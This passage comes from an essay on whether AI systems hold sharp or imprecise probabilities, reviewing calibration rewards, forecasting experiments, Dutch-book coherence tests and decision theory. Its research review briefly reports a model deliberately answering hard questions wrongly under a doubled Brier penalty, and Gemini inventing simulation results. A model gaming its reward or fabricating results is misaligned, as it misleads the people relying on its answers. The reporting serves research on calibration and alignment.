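The reward for correctness is necessary because, with the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0. With the extra point for a correct answer, a model that gives an answer with probability *p* of being right and states *p* as its confidence earns *p*² on average, so answers more likely to be right earn more on average.

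Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, tested what happens without this protection. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. On the easy ones, accuracy was 95 percent with a reward for correctness alone and 0.03 percent with the Brier score alone. They also tried a reward that kept the point for correctness but doubled the Brier penalty. An honest answer then earns 2*p*² − *p* on average, which is negative if *p* is below 0.5, so the model earns more by getting hard questions wrong on purpose. On the hardest questions of the kind Damani and colleagues used, accuracy fell from 21 percent to just under 10 percent.

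Dominance arguments assume that an agent's beliefs don't influence the facts they are about. A model that chooses its own answer has a good deal of control over whether "my answer is correct" is true. Forecasting avoids the problem, because the model can't affect the events it predicts.

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 5,120 yes-or-no questions about the news, with the logarithmic score as its reward. For each question, the model saw only information from before a cut-off date. They tested it on 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Its Brier score improved from 0.247 to 0.179, and its calibration error fell from 0.218 to 0.104. The initial Brier score was barely better than the 0.25 that comes from always answering 0.5.

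In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a larger model to search for evidence as well as to forecast. The training questions came from 1,028 events on the prediction market Polymarket, many of which the model forecast on several dates. On later events, its Brier score, summed over all outcomes, improved from 0.731 to 0.626. A forecast that spread probability evenly over the outcomes would have scored 0.771.

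Ye and colleagues also found that a common training step can distort the forecasts. A widely used algorithm samples several answers to the same question, compares their rewards and divides the differences by the standard deviation of the rewards. If the rewards vary more under one outcome than another, this division gives the first outcome too little weight. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 0.6 for some event, and the rewards vary twice as much if the event happens as if it doesn't. The division in effect halves the event's weight from 0.6 to 0.3 and leaves the other outcome's weight at 0.4, so the algorithm steers the model towards a forecast of 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. Ye and colleagues left the division out of their own training.

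Other faults can leave a forecast precise but wrong. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that models trained on outcomes for long enough may drift towards forecasts near 0 or 100 percent.

### What the training leaves open

None of these methods rewards a model for reporting a range. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), one version of the reward gave a response without a usable probability the worst possible Brier score. A milder version gave such a response 0.25, the same as a forecast of 0.5. *ConfTuner* (2025) uses a version of the Brier score on which a model does best by putting all its output probability on a single confidence value. Changing the reward wouldn't easily help, since no continuous rule with real-number penalties is strictly proper for ranges.

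*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives its reward from decisions, much as Schervish did with the price of a rain ticket. It asks a model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold, then averages the reward over all thresholds from 0 to 1. The averaged reward is equivalent to one point for a correct answer minus the Brier penalty. A system that has to act at every threshold needs some way to choose a cut-off, and it can use a single number to do so.

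A system with an imprecise belief could do well under any of these rewards by learning which number to give. The experiments therefore support the weakest reading of the forecast, that a system answers with a single number when asked. They don't show whether that number expresses a sharp belief or was picked from a range.

The rewards also apply only to questions that someone can score. The forecasts in Turtel and colleagues' data were about events days or weeks away. A question about the next century produces no reward during training, so a model's answer to it depends on how its training generalises. Even a much smaller change of subject weakened the results in Damani and colleagues' experiment. On six other sets of questions, the model's calibration error was 0.21, far lower than the 0.46 of the model trained on correctness alone but seven times its error on familiar questions.

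Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, gives a stronger argument that competence requires a system to represent probabilities. The argument concerns an agent that bets on what will happen after some course of action. If two histories call for opposite bets and the agent's memory doesn't distinguish them, the agent will sometimes bet wrongly. An agent that does well over many such bets must therefore keep track of the difference.

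This doesn't yet require exact probabilities. At even odds, an agent should bet on an event whether its probability is 0.7 or 0.9, so an observer couldn't tell from perfect play which it was. Nayebi then lets the agent choose between a bet on the event and a lottery with a known chance of winning, and repeats the choice with different lotteries. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and no mistakes, the agent's choices determine the probability to within about 0.05, and more lotteries would determine it more closely.

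So finely graded tasks can force a competent agent to make fine distinctions. But in Nayebi's setting each event has a definite probability given the history, and the agent succeeds by acting as if it knew that probability. This is closer to the fair coin, for which defenders of imprecise credences already accept sharp ones, than to the mystery coin. Nayebi also notes that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions its tasks never test.

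### The complete class theorem

Thornley's list of theorems included the complete class theorem, which the statistician Abraham Wald proved in the 1940s. Suppose a shopkeeper has to choose her stock before she knows whether it will rain. She cares only about her average profit, which depends on the weather:

| Stock | Profit if it rains | Profit if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrellas | $80 | $0 |
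| Mixed goods | $60 | $40 |
| Sunglasses | $0 | $60 |
| Hats | $20 | $50 |

No other single choice is better than hats in both kinds of weather. But if she tosses a fair coin to decide between mixed goods and sunglasses, she makes an average of $30 if it rains and $50 if it stays dry. Hats do worse than that in the rain and no better when it stays dry, so the coin toss dominates them.

Umbrellas, mixed goods and sunglasses are all undominated, and each is best for some credence in rain. Sunglasses are best when that credence is at most 1/4, mixed goods when it is between 1/4 and 2/3, and umbrellas when it is at least 2/3. Hats are never best. Wald's theorem extends this match between undominated policies and credences to every finite case.

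To see why, we can plot each policy as a point, with profit in the rain on one axis and profit in dry weather on the other. If the shopkeeper can randomise, the available policies fill the area between the points. An undominated policy lies on the upper right edge of this area. We can draw a straight line through it with the whole area on one side, and the line's slope gives the relative weights of rain and dry weather.

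The weights need not be anyone's beliefs. Suppose the shopkeeper's credence in rain ranges from 0.2 to 0.8, and she chooses the policy with the best worst-case expectation. She will stock mixed goods with probability 3/4 and sunglasses with probability 1/4, which gives her an average of $45 whatever the weather. This policy is best only for a credence in rain of 1/4. An observer who knew the theorem might conclude that she had a sharp credence of 1/4, although she favors no number in her range. If we swap the two columns of profits, she will behave as if her credence in rain were 3/4, even though her belief is the same.

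Clifton and DiGiovanni conclude that a prior which fits an agent's decisions after the fact may have nothing to do with its beliefs. A reader objected that an agent which might have to bet on any question must settle its odds in advance, and may only choose odds inside its credal set. If so, the prior that fits its behaviour would at least be one of the probability functions in that set, though the choice among them would still be arbitrary.

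### Two models of limited agents

Real agents can't do all the calculations that orthodox Bayesianism requires. Researchers have developed two detailed theories of how a limited agent should reason, and only one of them uses precise credences.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published the theory of logical induction in 2016. It concerns uncertainty about facts that follow from what an agent already knows, such as whether some distant digit of π is even. An orthodox Bayesian must be certain of every such fact, which is impossible for any computer.

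A logical inductor instead gives each statement of logic and mathematics a price from 0 to 1, and revises the prices each day as it proves more statements. Traders, which are computer programs that run reasonably fast, can buy or sell $1 tickets on the statements at those prices. A trader exploits the market if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses do not. By definition, no such trader can exploit a logical inductor's prices. One way to build a logical inductor is to combine the traders' strategies, giving each a limited budget, and choose prices each day at which the combination can make almost no profit.

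The prices converge to values that obey the probability axioms. Before that they may be incoherent, and a trader may make a limited profit. If no fast program can find a pattern in a series of digits, the prices of statements that a digit is even will approach 0.5 long before anyone has calculated the digits.

This is a good model of how a limited agent could have exact credences and improve them. But like de Finetti's argument, it assumes exact credences from the start, because the inductor must buy and sell at the same price. The exact numbers are also partly arbitrary, since two logical inductors can give the same statement different prices for a long time, and may disagree forever about some statements that can be neither proved nor disproved.

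Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher who developed infra-Bayesianism with Alexander Appel, described it on the podcast AXRP (2021) as a framework for cases in which none of an agent's hypotheses correctly describes the world. Bayesian guarantees of successful learning usually assume that one of the hypotheses is true. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* argues that this assumption is unrealistic because the world is too complex for a limited agent to describe exactly.

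Suppose an agent watches a stream of 0s and 1s. Every second digit is 0, and the rest come from a process too complicated for the agent to model. Each of a Bayesian's hypotheses must give exact probabilities for the whole stream, so hypotheses that are right about the simple half may lose credibility because they predict the other half badly. An infra-Bayesian can have a hypothesis that covers only the simple half. This hypothesis is the set of all probability functions on which every second digit is 0. The agent then chooses the policy with the best worst-case expectation.

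As in the painted coin example, an agent that follows the worst-case rule may pay to avoid information. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* describes infra-Bayesianism as building on imprecise probability. One of its additions is a different way of updating, in which the agent keeps a record of what its plan would have earned if the evidence had turned out otherwise. With the painted coin, this leads the agent to take the bet, as it planned to before looking.

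Later work has studied how such agents learn. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) considers an agent that repeatedly chooses among several options with uncertain payoffs. The payoffs may come from any distribution in a credal set, and the agent has to learn what that set is. It aims to do as well as it could have guaranteed if it had known the set. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) develops the theory for more complicated, multi-stage environments. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) reports an advantage over ordinary reinforcement learning, though the advantage is in worst-case performance, which is what infra-Bayesian agents are designed for.

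The two theories show that we can't infer from computational limits alone whether a capable agent will have precise credences. Exact prices suit an agent that has to trade with anyone who spots a mistake, while sets of functions suit one that needs guarantees in a world it can only partly model. Advanced AI systems may face both problems.

Infra-Bayesianism also differs from DiGiovanni's view. In *Should you go with your best guess?*, he argues that evidence can give an agent reason to suspend judgment, not merely that agents should avoid precise credences about environments more complex than themselves. He leaves open whether even an ideal agent with unlimited computing power could have such a reason.

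### Can performance settle how precise beliefs should be?

If agents with precise credences do better, then capable agents will presumably have them. Clifton and DiGiovanni argue that "doing better" can't settle whether capable agents will have precise credences, because each exact definition of it either allows a wide range of beliefs or relies on further assumptions.

An agent can avoid dominated policies while holding any of many different beliefs, as Wald's theorem shows. Theorists judge logical induction by another standard, success in the long run. But guarantees of long-run success assume that the agent gets unlimited data and can recover from its mistakes. They provide little assurance about decisions that nobody can repeat or outcomes too distant to observe.

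One could also trust whatever methods have worked in the past. *Winning isn't enough* gives the example of trusting your gut, which may work well for judging people and badly for predicting the stock market. We can explain the difference by how people acquire their intuitions. But a method's past success is a reason to trust it on a new problem only if similar causes are at work there, and we need some prior belief about when they are. If we justify that belief by its own past success, the same question arises again. Clifton and DiGiovanni conclude that we eventually have to rely on principles, such as a preference for simpler hypotheses, that we accept for reasons other than past success. These principles might lead someone to a precise prior, but Clifton and DiGiovanni favour suspending judgment when the principles don't determine an answer.

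This is a strong argument about what could justify precise beliefs, but a weaker objection to a prediction about AI. Developers can train systems on a set of test problems without first justifying that choice. If precise systems score better on those problems, training will favour precise systems. The argument does show that this result would depend on the problems chosen and wouldn't establish which beliefs are reasonable on other problems.

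Defenders of precision can point to the records of human forecasters. In an argument DiGiovanni discusses, Gregory Lewis notes that people who give exact probabilities for difficult geopolitical questions do better than chance. Lewis infers that similar guesses about which actions have good effects should also be better than nothing. On this view, someone who reports a wide range discards information.

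DiGiovanni replies that beating chance doesn't show that exact forecasts beat imprecise ones, because reporting a range is not the same as guessing at random. He grants that very wide ranges might lose information in geopolitics. But the questions that matter most for the distant future involve long and unprecedented chains of causes, and nobody has a record of forecasting those. The evidence also may not support an exact answer about how far to trust an extrapolation from geopolitics to these questions.

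Forecasting records also support only limited precision. Clifton, in *You probably already like imprecise probabilities*, imagines a friend who says the chance of rain tomorrow is 0.50496847. Most people would find the last few digits absurd, and Clifton thinks this shows they already accept some imprecision. One commenter replies that 0.5 is just as precise, since it is also a single number, and that the extra digits only suggest a stability the forecast doesn't have. Another says exact credences are an ideal for reasoners to approximate, so it is no objection that nobody has them.

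Both replies are fair defences of the norm, but neither gives us a reason to expect training to produce such exact beliefs. Even if 0.50496847 were exactly right, it would improve the expected Brier score by only about 0.000025 compared with 0.5. Chance variation on a single question is about 200 times as large. Showing with reasonable confidence that 0.50496847 was better would take around 160,000 resolved questions of this kind, about thirty times as many as Turtel and colleagues used to train their model.

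## What tests of language models' probabilities have found

Language models will give an exact probability for almost any question, and researchers can check whether these probabilities are coherent without waiting to see what happens. Several groups did this in 2026. Most of the models they tested gave incoherent answers when asked each question in a separate conversation, though some became nearly coherent when given related questions together. It is much harder to tell whether any of these models has a sharp belief behind its answers.

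### Dutch books against fifteen models

The most thorough of these studies, Andrews and Sarkar's *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026), used questions about share prices. Andrews and Sarkar chose 50 trading dates from August to December 2025 and two stocks for each date, for a total of 100 stock-days. For each stock-day, they gave a model the stock's previous 60 daily returns, measured in standard deviations, and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in some range. The four basic ranges were below −1, from −1 to 0, from 0 to 1, and above 1. These combine into 14 events, excluding the impossible and certain ones. Each question went to the model in a separate session, as if from a different user. Including later variations on the design, Andrews and Sarkar collected 365,100 answers.

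They treated each answer as a price and used a linear program, a standard method of optimisation, to find the best Dutch book. Let *p*ᵢ be the model's probability for event *i*, let *v*ᵢ be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and let *b*ᵢ be the bookmaker's stake, which is negative for a bet against the event. The program chooses stakes whose sizes add up to at most 1, so as to make the bookmaker's worst possible result as good as it can be:

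profit = max over *b* of the lowest value, in any outcome, of Σ *b*ᵢ(*v*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ)

By de Finetti's theorem, this profit is zero exactly when the answers are coherent.

In one case, a model gave probability 0.4000 to a stock's return being between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to it being between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to it being between −1 and 1. The first two should add up to the third but fall short by 0.0334. A bookmaker who buys a third of a ticket on each narrow range and sells a third of a ticket on the wide one gains about 0.011 whatever the stock does. Raising the first two probabilities by about 0.011 and lowering the third by the same amount would make them add up. In general, if the bookmaker's guaranteed profit is δ, some coherent forecast is within δ of every answer, and no coherent forecast is closer.

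The fifteen models were Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Fable 5; GPT-5.6 Luna, Sol and Terra; Gemini 3.5 Flash; and six models with downloadable weights: GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-235B-A22B, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Llama-4 Maverick and Mistral Small 3.2. The average profit per unit staked ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, whose answers were typically within a fifth of a percentage point of being coherent, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, whose answers were off by about 20 points. Even for GPT-OSS-120B, the profit was at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days and at least 0.01 on six, whereas rounding could account for no more than 0.00005.

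The models differed much less in accuracy, with average Brier scores ranging from 0.197 to 0.216. The more coherent models still tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.91 between the two rankings. Some of the newer models may have learned from data that covered the test period, which would have improved their scores for both coherence and accuracy.

### Linked questions and irrelevant remarks

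Andrews and Sarkar ran their further experiments on GPT-OSS-120B. When they added questions about two stocks at once, such as whether both would fall sharply, the bookmaker's average profit rose by 0.0024. Some of that increase could come from the larger number of questions, since each one gives the bookmaker another bet. They therefore compared sets of eight questions that differed only in how closely the questions were connected. A linked set includes an event and all its parts, so its answers must satisfy one more equation, in which the probabilities of the parts add up to that of the event. The profit was 0.001 higher for linked sets than unlinked ones when the questions were about two stocks, and 0.002 higher when they were about two days.

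Remarks that should make no difference also made the answers less coherent, in some cases by a factor of ten. Even mentioning that the person asking had drunk coffee that morning significantly increased incoherence. The largest increases came from a remark that the person's gut feeling was "around 70%" and from one expressing optimism. The 70% remark was the same for every question, including questions about opposite events. If it pulled every answer towards 70%, the probabilities of an event and its opposite would no longer add up to 100%.

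The answers became more coherent when the prompt listed how often past returns had fallen in each range, but less coherent when it included a news headline about the company or instructions to start from past frequencies and then apply judgment. Questions about a single day's return two, five or ten years ahead produced an average profit of 0.007 to 0.008, more than three times the average for questions about the next day's return. The prompts for the long-range questions were also more complicated, so the longer horizon may not fully explain the difference.

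Putting all 14 questions in a single prompt almost eliminated GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence, leaving about as much as rounding would produce.

### Coherence and updating within one conversation

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found the same contrast on questions about politics, technology and entertainment. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen-2.5-32B on 30 groups of related questions. Ten groups tested whether the probabilities of exhaustive alternatives added up to 1, ten whether two descriptions of one event got the same probability, and ten whether an event was at least as probable as anything that implied it. For example, a film can't be more likely to get a review score of at least 95 percent than one of at least 90 percent. When asked each question in a separate chat, almost every model failed more than half of the groups on each test. When asked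 the questions in one chat, Gemini failed three of the 30 groups and Gemma failed one.

Filbry and colleagues also used two games to examine how models revise probabilities as evidence comes in. In Twenty Questions, the model asks yes-or-no questions to identify an animal. They compared its probabilities for the candidates with the ones Bayes' rule would yield from the model's own estimates of how likely each answer was for each animal. In ProteinWorld, which they invented, the model runs experiments to classify a fictional protein. It receives exact starting probabilities and an exact description of how the experiments behave, so there is one correct answer at each step.

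Without step-by-step reasoning, all five models in this part of the study updated badly, and by the end their probability for the true answer was at least 30 percentage points lower than an ideal Bayesian agent's. Three of the five also had a reasoning mode, and turning it on brought them close to the correct probabilities in the simple version of ProteinWorld. Gemma-4-31B matched the ideal agent there, and in Twenty Questions its updates stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

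A harder version of ProteinWorld has no exact formula for the answer and requires a computer simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified this but had no way to run a simulation, so it made up the results. With access to Python, it wrote a working simulation and performed as well as the ideal agent. These results show that a model can carry out Bayesian updating when a problem supplies all the probabilities. Defenders of imprecise credences accept exact numbers in such problems, just as they do for a fair coin.

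### Two readings of the same model

Test results can also depend on how a researcher extracts a probability from a model. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, compared Qwen3.8-27B with Jev, a commercial model that answers a question with a probability instead of text. They used 160 items, each with three possible labels, exactly one of which was correct. Some items asked whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. For each label, they asked the models whether it was correct and, separately, whether it was incorrect, which gave 480 pairs of questions.

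With Qwen's reasoning mode off, they measured its probabilities in two ways, using the probability it assigned to "yes" as the first word of its answer and the number it wrote when asked for a probability.

| | Average distance of the pair's sum from 1 | Pairs leaning "yes" to both | Pairs leaning "no" to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | 31 | 1 |
| Qwen, first word | 0.293 | 4 | 196 |
| Qwen, written number | 0.122 | 47 | 10 |

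The two readings of Qwen err in opposite directions. Judged by its first word, the model rejected both a statement and its negation in 196 pairs, but when it wrote a number, it more often accepted both. If the model has a single probability for each statement, at least one of these readings must misrepresent it. The written numbers were also crude, since 70 percent of them were either 0.05 or 0.95.

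Jev was more coherent on pairs, but its errors accumulated over three labels. When Li and colleagues asked about each label separately, its three probabilities added up to 1.14 on average, and to more than 1 on 159 of the 160 items. When they asked it to choose among the labels in a single question, its probabilities always added up to 1.

### Whether stronger models do better

The evidence that stronger models are more coherent is mixed. Andrews and Sarkar ranked GPT-OSS-120B above newer and more capable models such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They used each provider's default reasoning setting, so part of the difference may come from how much each model reasoned. In Filbry and colleagues' tests, turning on reasoning improved updating in all three models that allowed it. Li and colleagues cite another comparison in which GPT-5 gave complementary events probabilities that added up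 to almost exactly 1.

Reasoning doesn't remove every inconsistency, though. Daniel Paleka and colleagues developed an earlier test in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024). They imagined a trader dealing with an automated market whose starting prices are the model's probabilities, and counted a group of answers as inconsistent if the trader could guarantee a profit of at least one cent per dollar of the market's subsidy. A model that gives an event 0.6 and its negation 0.5 narrowly fails. The test is stricter near 0 and 1, where probabilities of 0.02 and 0.93 fail even though they add up to 0.95. According to Andrews's *Revealed Rationality* (2026), Paleka and colleagues found substantial inconsistency even in models that reasoned at length, and also found that more consistent forecasters were more accurate.

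Model size also doesn't reliably predict coherence. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, asked small models the same factual questions in a Russian yes-or-no format and an English true-or-false format. A bookmaker trading on the differences would have made an average guaranteed profit of 0.151 per unit staked against Qwen2.5-1.5B, 0.021 against the 3-billion-parameter version and 0.064 against the 7-billion-parameter version. The 7-billion-parameter version was almost perfectly coherent about capital cities but very inconsistent about the heights of mountains and the lengths of rivers.

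The 7-billion-parameter model's coherence within a single format was also less impressive than it looked, because the model gave probabilities close to 0 or 1 on almost every question, including those about fictional people and places, where it had no basis for an answer. Andrews and Sarkar point out that even a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150 percent is coherent.

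### Training models to be coherent

Predicting text does not by itself make a model coherent across conversations. Dragonevskiy proves this with an example. Suppose half of the texts a model learns from assert some claim and half deny it, and the two groups of authors tend to write in different styles. If 80 percent of the texts in the first style assert the claim and only 20 percent in the second do, a model that predicts the texts perfectly will give the claim a probability of 0.8 when a question is in the first style and 0.2 when it is in the second. A trader can sell the model a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true for 80 cents in one conversation, buy it back for 20 cents in another, and keep 60 cents whether or not the claim is true. More text of the same kind won't remove the gap, because the training penalty never compares the two answers.

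Andrews proposes adding such a comparison to training, with the guaranteed Dutch-book profit as a penalty. Developers could compute it for any group of logically related questions, even those whose answers nobody knows. *Revealed Rationality* contains no experiments, but Dragonevskiy tried a similar penalty on Qwen2.5-1.5B. In the first attempt, two of four runs became coherent by losing touch with the truth. Dragonevskiy identified two ways this can happen: a model may give every claim a probability of 0.5, or it may adopt extreme probabilities that agree with one another but not with the facts. Adding a Brier penalty on facts with known answers largely solved the problem:

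| Training | Profit from a statement and its negation (median) | Profit from one statement in two formats (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| Facts only | 0.282 | 0.116 |
| Facts and Brier penalty | 0.118 | 0.137 |
| Facts, Brier penalty and Dutch-book penalty | 0.0015 | 0.041 |

The model with both penalties was about as accurate on new facts as the one trained on facts alone (85 percent versus 83 percent). The same settings worked less well on a 7-billion-parameter model, where one of four runs collapsed.

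Training a model for accuracy can also make it more coherent. Andrews reports that Chandak and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on forecasting outcomes reduced inconsistencies on Paleka's test, although the reward did not target them. These results support part of step 2, since developers can make a model more coherent on purpose and may do so without trying.

These tests don't support the claim that advanced AI systems will hold sharp beliefs. A Dutch-book penalty of this kind relies on de Finetti's rule that a bet has a single price for both buying and selling, so it assumes exact probabilities. Dragonevskiy suggests letting a model state separate buying and selling prices, with a wide gap meaning that it has no basis for a commitment, but has not tested this. Andrews notes that some people may want a system facing real uncertainty to prefer known risks to unknown ones, which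 it cannot do if it maximises expected utility under a single probability function.

### Near-expert forecasts

Forecasting systems built on language models nearly match expert humans, even though the models are incoherent. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on the forecasting site Metaculus. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a difference well within chance (*p* = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, their lead had been 20 points. Four professionals still ranked above every individual bot. The Forecasting Research Institute concludes that AI models have likely also matched superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, on a separate test (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*).

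The comparison with the coherence tests is indirect because in those tests the models answered on their own, whereas tournament bots can also search the web and combine forecasts. In one forecasting system that Andrews describes, for example, a supervising agent reconciles different forecasts of the same event. The bots might therefore be more coherent than the models they use. Human experts aren't a standard of perfect coherence either, since psychologists have documented incoherent probability judgments in people for decades.

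Even so, a forecaster can be slightly incoherent and still very accurate. If the guaranteed profit on a set of answers is δ, the improvement in average Brier score that the forecaster could guarantee by becoming coherent is at most δ². For a profit of 0.002, that is 0.000004, which no forecasting tournament could detect. For a profit of 0.2, it could be as much as 0.04, about twice the gap between the best and worst Brier scores among Andrews and Sarkar's fifteen models. Serious incoherence can therefore make forecasts much less accurate, but halving the guaranteed profit cuts the maximum guaranteed improvement to a quarter. Pressure to forecast accurately should make systems approximately coherent but do little to remove the incoherence that remains.

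A bookmaker would still have reason to exploit a slightly incoherent forecaster, because the profit from a Dutch book shrinks only in proportion to the incoherence. But tournaments don't let anyone trade against a forecaster's answers. The near-tie on Metaculus suggests that exact coherence isn't necessary for expert-level forecasting, but it isn't evidence about whether the forecasters' beliefs are sharp.

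### Noise, context or a real range

Suppose a model gives an event a probability of 0.55 under one wording of a question and 0.65 under another. It may have a single sharp credence, such as 0.6, which it reports with some error. It may have a different sharp credence in each context. Or it may have an imprecise credence, such as 0.5 to 0.7, from which it picks a number each time it is asked. Incoherent answers like these are compatible with all three explanations.

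The third explanation can be made to fit any set of answers. By Walley's condition, an agent with ranges of prices avoids sure loss if some probability function lies within every range. If we replace each of a model's answers with a range extending δ on either side, the ranges meet this condition once δ reaches the Dutch-book profit. On average, δ would have to be about 0.2 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B and about 20 for Mistral Small 3.2. But the same answers from a model that misreported sharp credences would require the same ranges, so this calculation can't distinguish imprecision from error.

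Asking a model the same question repeatedly is a partial test of whether its incoherence is error. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer all five times to 95 percent of the questions, and averaging its answers removed little of its incoherence. Jev's answers to a statement and its negation were about five times as inconsistent as random variation between repetitions would explain. So most of the incoherence isn't random noise, at least in these two models. It could still be error that depends on the wording, which would recur each time the same question is asked. Li and colleagues didn't test paraphrases, but they mention an audit in which Jev's answers to a statement and its negation were no more inconsistent than its answers to two wordings of the same question.

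The improvement within a single conversation and Dragonevskiy's example of the two writing styles both fit the second explanation, that models have separate credences in separate contexts. But a model that sees all the questions together can also adjust its answers until they add up. In that case, its coherence would not show that it had a settled probability for any of the events beforehand.

A more direct approach is to ask for a range. In *Credal Wrapper for Uncertainty Modelling in Sparse Geological Data* (2026), Yang and colleagues prompted models for lower and upper probabilities, and also constructed ranges from several separate answers. Combining separate answers would produce a range for a model that has one credence but reports it noisily, and almost no range for a model that repeats itself exactly, even if its beliefs are imprecise. When prompted for lower and upper probabilities,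 people often give a range to express modesty about a best guess, and a model could have learned to do the same. No ordinary scoring rule would have trained it to report a range honestly.

The tests in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) measure how a model uses words such as "likely", which might seem a more natural way to express an imprecise belief. The model describes a number with a word or phrase and then turns the phrase back into a number. If 70 percent becomes "likely" and then 75 percent, the word may cover both figures. The model's use of words could be loose even if its credences were exact.

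Engineers can also build imprecision into a system. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) belongs to a line of work that represents a model's uncertainty with a set of probability distributions, called a credal set. Dragonevskiy describes one such method, which derives probability ranges from several differently trained add-ons to a single model. This shows that a system with a credal set is feasible, but the set reflects disagreement among the add-ons and provides little evidence about the beliefs of an ordinary model.

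Choices between known and unknown risks can in principle reveal more. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) offered models, including Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B, a choice between an urn with 25 red and 25 black balls and an urn with 50 balls in an unknown mixture. Most of the models chose the known urn nearly every time, far more often than people typically do. But if the bet is on red, a model with a sharp credence below 0.5 in drawing red from the unknown urn would make the same choice. A single sharp credence can't explain the pattern if the model also prefers the known urn when the bet is on black. Even then, the model might be repeating what it has read about Ellsberg's experiment, or it might suspect, as some people may, that the bet is rigged.

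Some researchers look for probabilities inside the network using a probe, a small program that converts the network's internal activity into an answer. Li and colleagues mention a method that trains the probe to make its probabilities for a statement and its negation add up to 1. Such a probe can help identify which statements a model treats as true. But its output can't show that the model's own beliefs are coherent or sharp, because the probe is trained towards coherence and returns one number for each statement.

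Stated probabilities may also differ from the ones that guide a model's behaviour. Andrews cites work by Yamin and colleagues in which models' stated probabilities didn't fully explain their choices, and recommends a test that uses choices alone. A model would repeatedly divide a budget between tickets that pay out in different circumstances and whose prices vary. A theorem by Echenique and Saito gives the exact conditions under which a finite set of such choices fits one probability function and one utility function on which each extra dollar is worth no more than the last. Economists have developed similar tests for the worst-case rule.

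Suppose a ticket that pays $1 if it rains costs 40 cents, and one that pays $1 if it stays dry costs 60. A cautious bettor with a credence of 0.5 in rain will normally buy more of the cheaper rain tickets. A bettor who follows the worst-case rule with a range of 0.3 to 0.7 will buy equal numbers of each, at any price for rain from 30 to 70 cents, as long as the two prices add up to a dollar. Choices like these would be evidence of an imprecise belief if they recurred across different budgets and descriptions. As of August 2026, Andrews knew of no study that had applied Echenique and Saito's test to language models. A model that passed it might still have an imprecise belief and choose by one probability function from its credal set.

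## What follows for forecasts about AI goals

Even if better tests one day showed that an AI system had an exact credence in every proposition, we still wouldn't know its goals. Two medical systems could both give a drug a 70 percent chance of curing a patient but make opposite recommendations because one had the goal of helping the patient recover and the other had the goal of letting the patient die. Andrews notes that a language model can satisfy the axioms of rationality while pursuing misaligned objectives, and cites work by Mazeika and colleagues in which larger models mostly obeyed the axioms of expected utility but sometimes had unappealing goals.

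People have nevertheless often used coherence arguments to predict what AI systems will pursue. Thornley, writing as EJT, considers such arguments a moderately important part of the basic case for existential risk from AI.

### Does coherence make a system pursue goals?

These writers worry about systems that are goal-directed in the sense that they consistently do whatever makes certain outcomes more likely. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued that coherence doesn't imply this. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, explains the argument with a creature that just twitches on the ground. The twitching maximises a utility function that assigns 1 if the creature does exactly what it in fact does after each possible history of the world, and 0 otherwise. Any behaviour maximises some function of this kind, so learning that a system maximises some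 utility function doesn't rule out any behaviour. Bales rejected his Informativeness premise for the same reason.

The trick also makes the creature's credences irrelevant to its choices. Its utility depends only on the history so far and on its next movement, so the same movement is best under every probability function. An observer could attribute any beliefs to it, sharp or imprecise.

Yudkowsky's argument applies to agents that spend resources on something they want. In an example from *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, a trader starts with eight apples and one orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. She ends up with five apples and one orange, three apples fewer than she started with. We could use Shah's trick to defend her trades by supposing that she enjoys that exact sequence. But if we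 know that she wants fruit and doesn't care about the trading itself, her trades are a mistake however much she values oranges relative to apples.

Shah and Yudkowsky therefore disagree more about what we may assume than about the mathematics. Yudkowsky grants that the theorem doesn't determine what an agent should value, and Shah's argument doesn't apply to an agent we already know cares about outcomes. The assumption that an AI system will care about outcomes needs separate support, and training provides some. Developers often reward systems for results, such as a program that passes its tests, and a system that traded in circles would get less reward.

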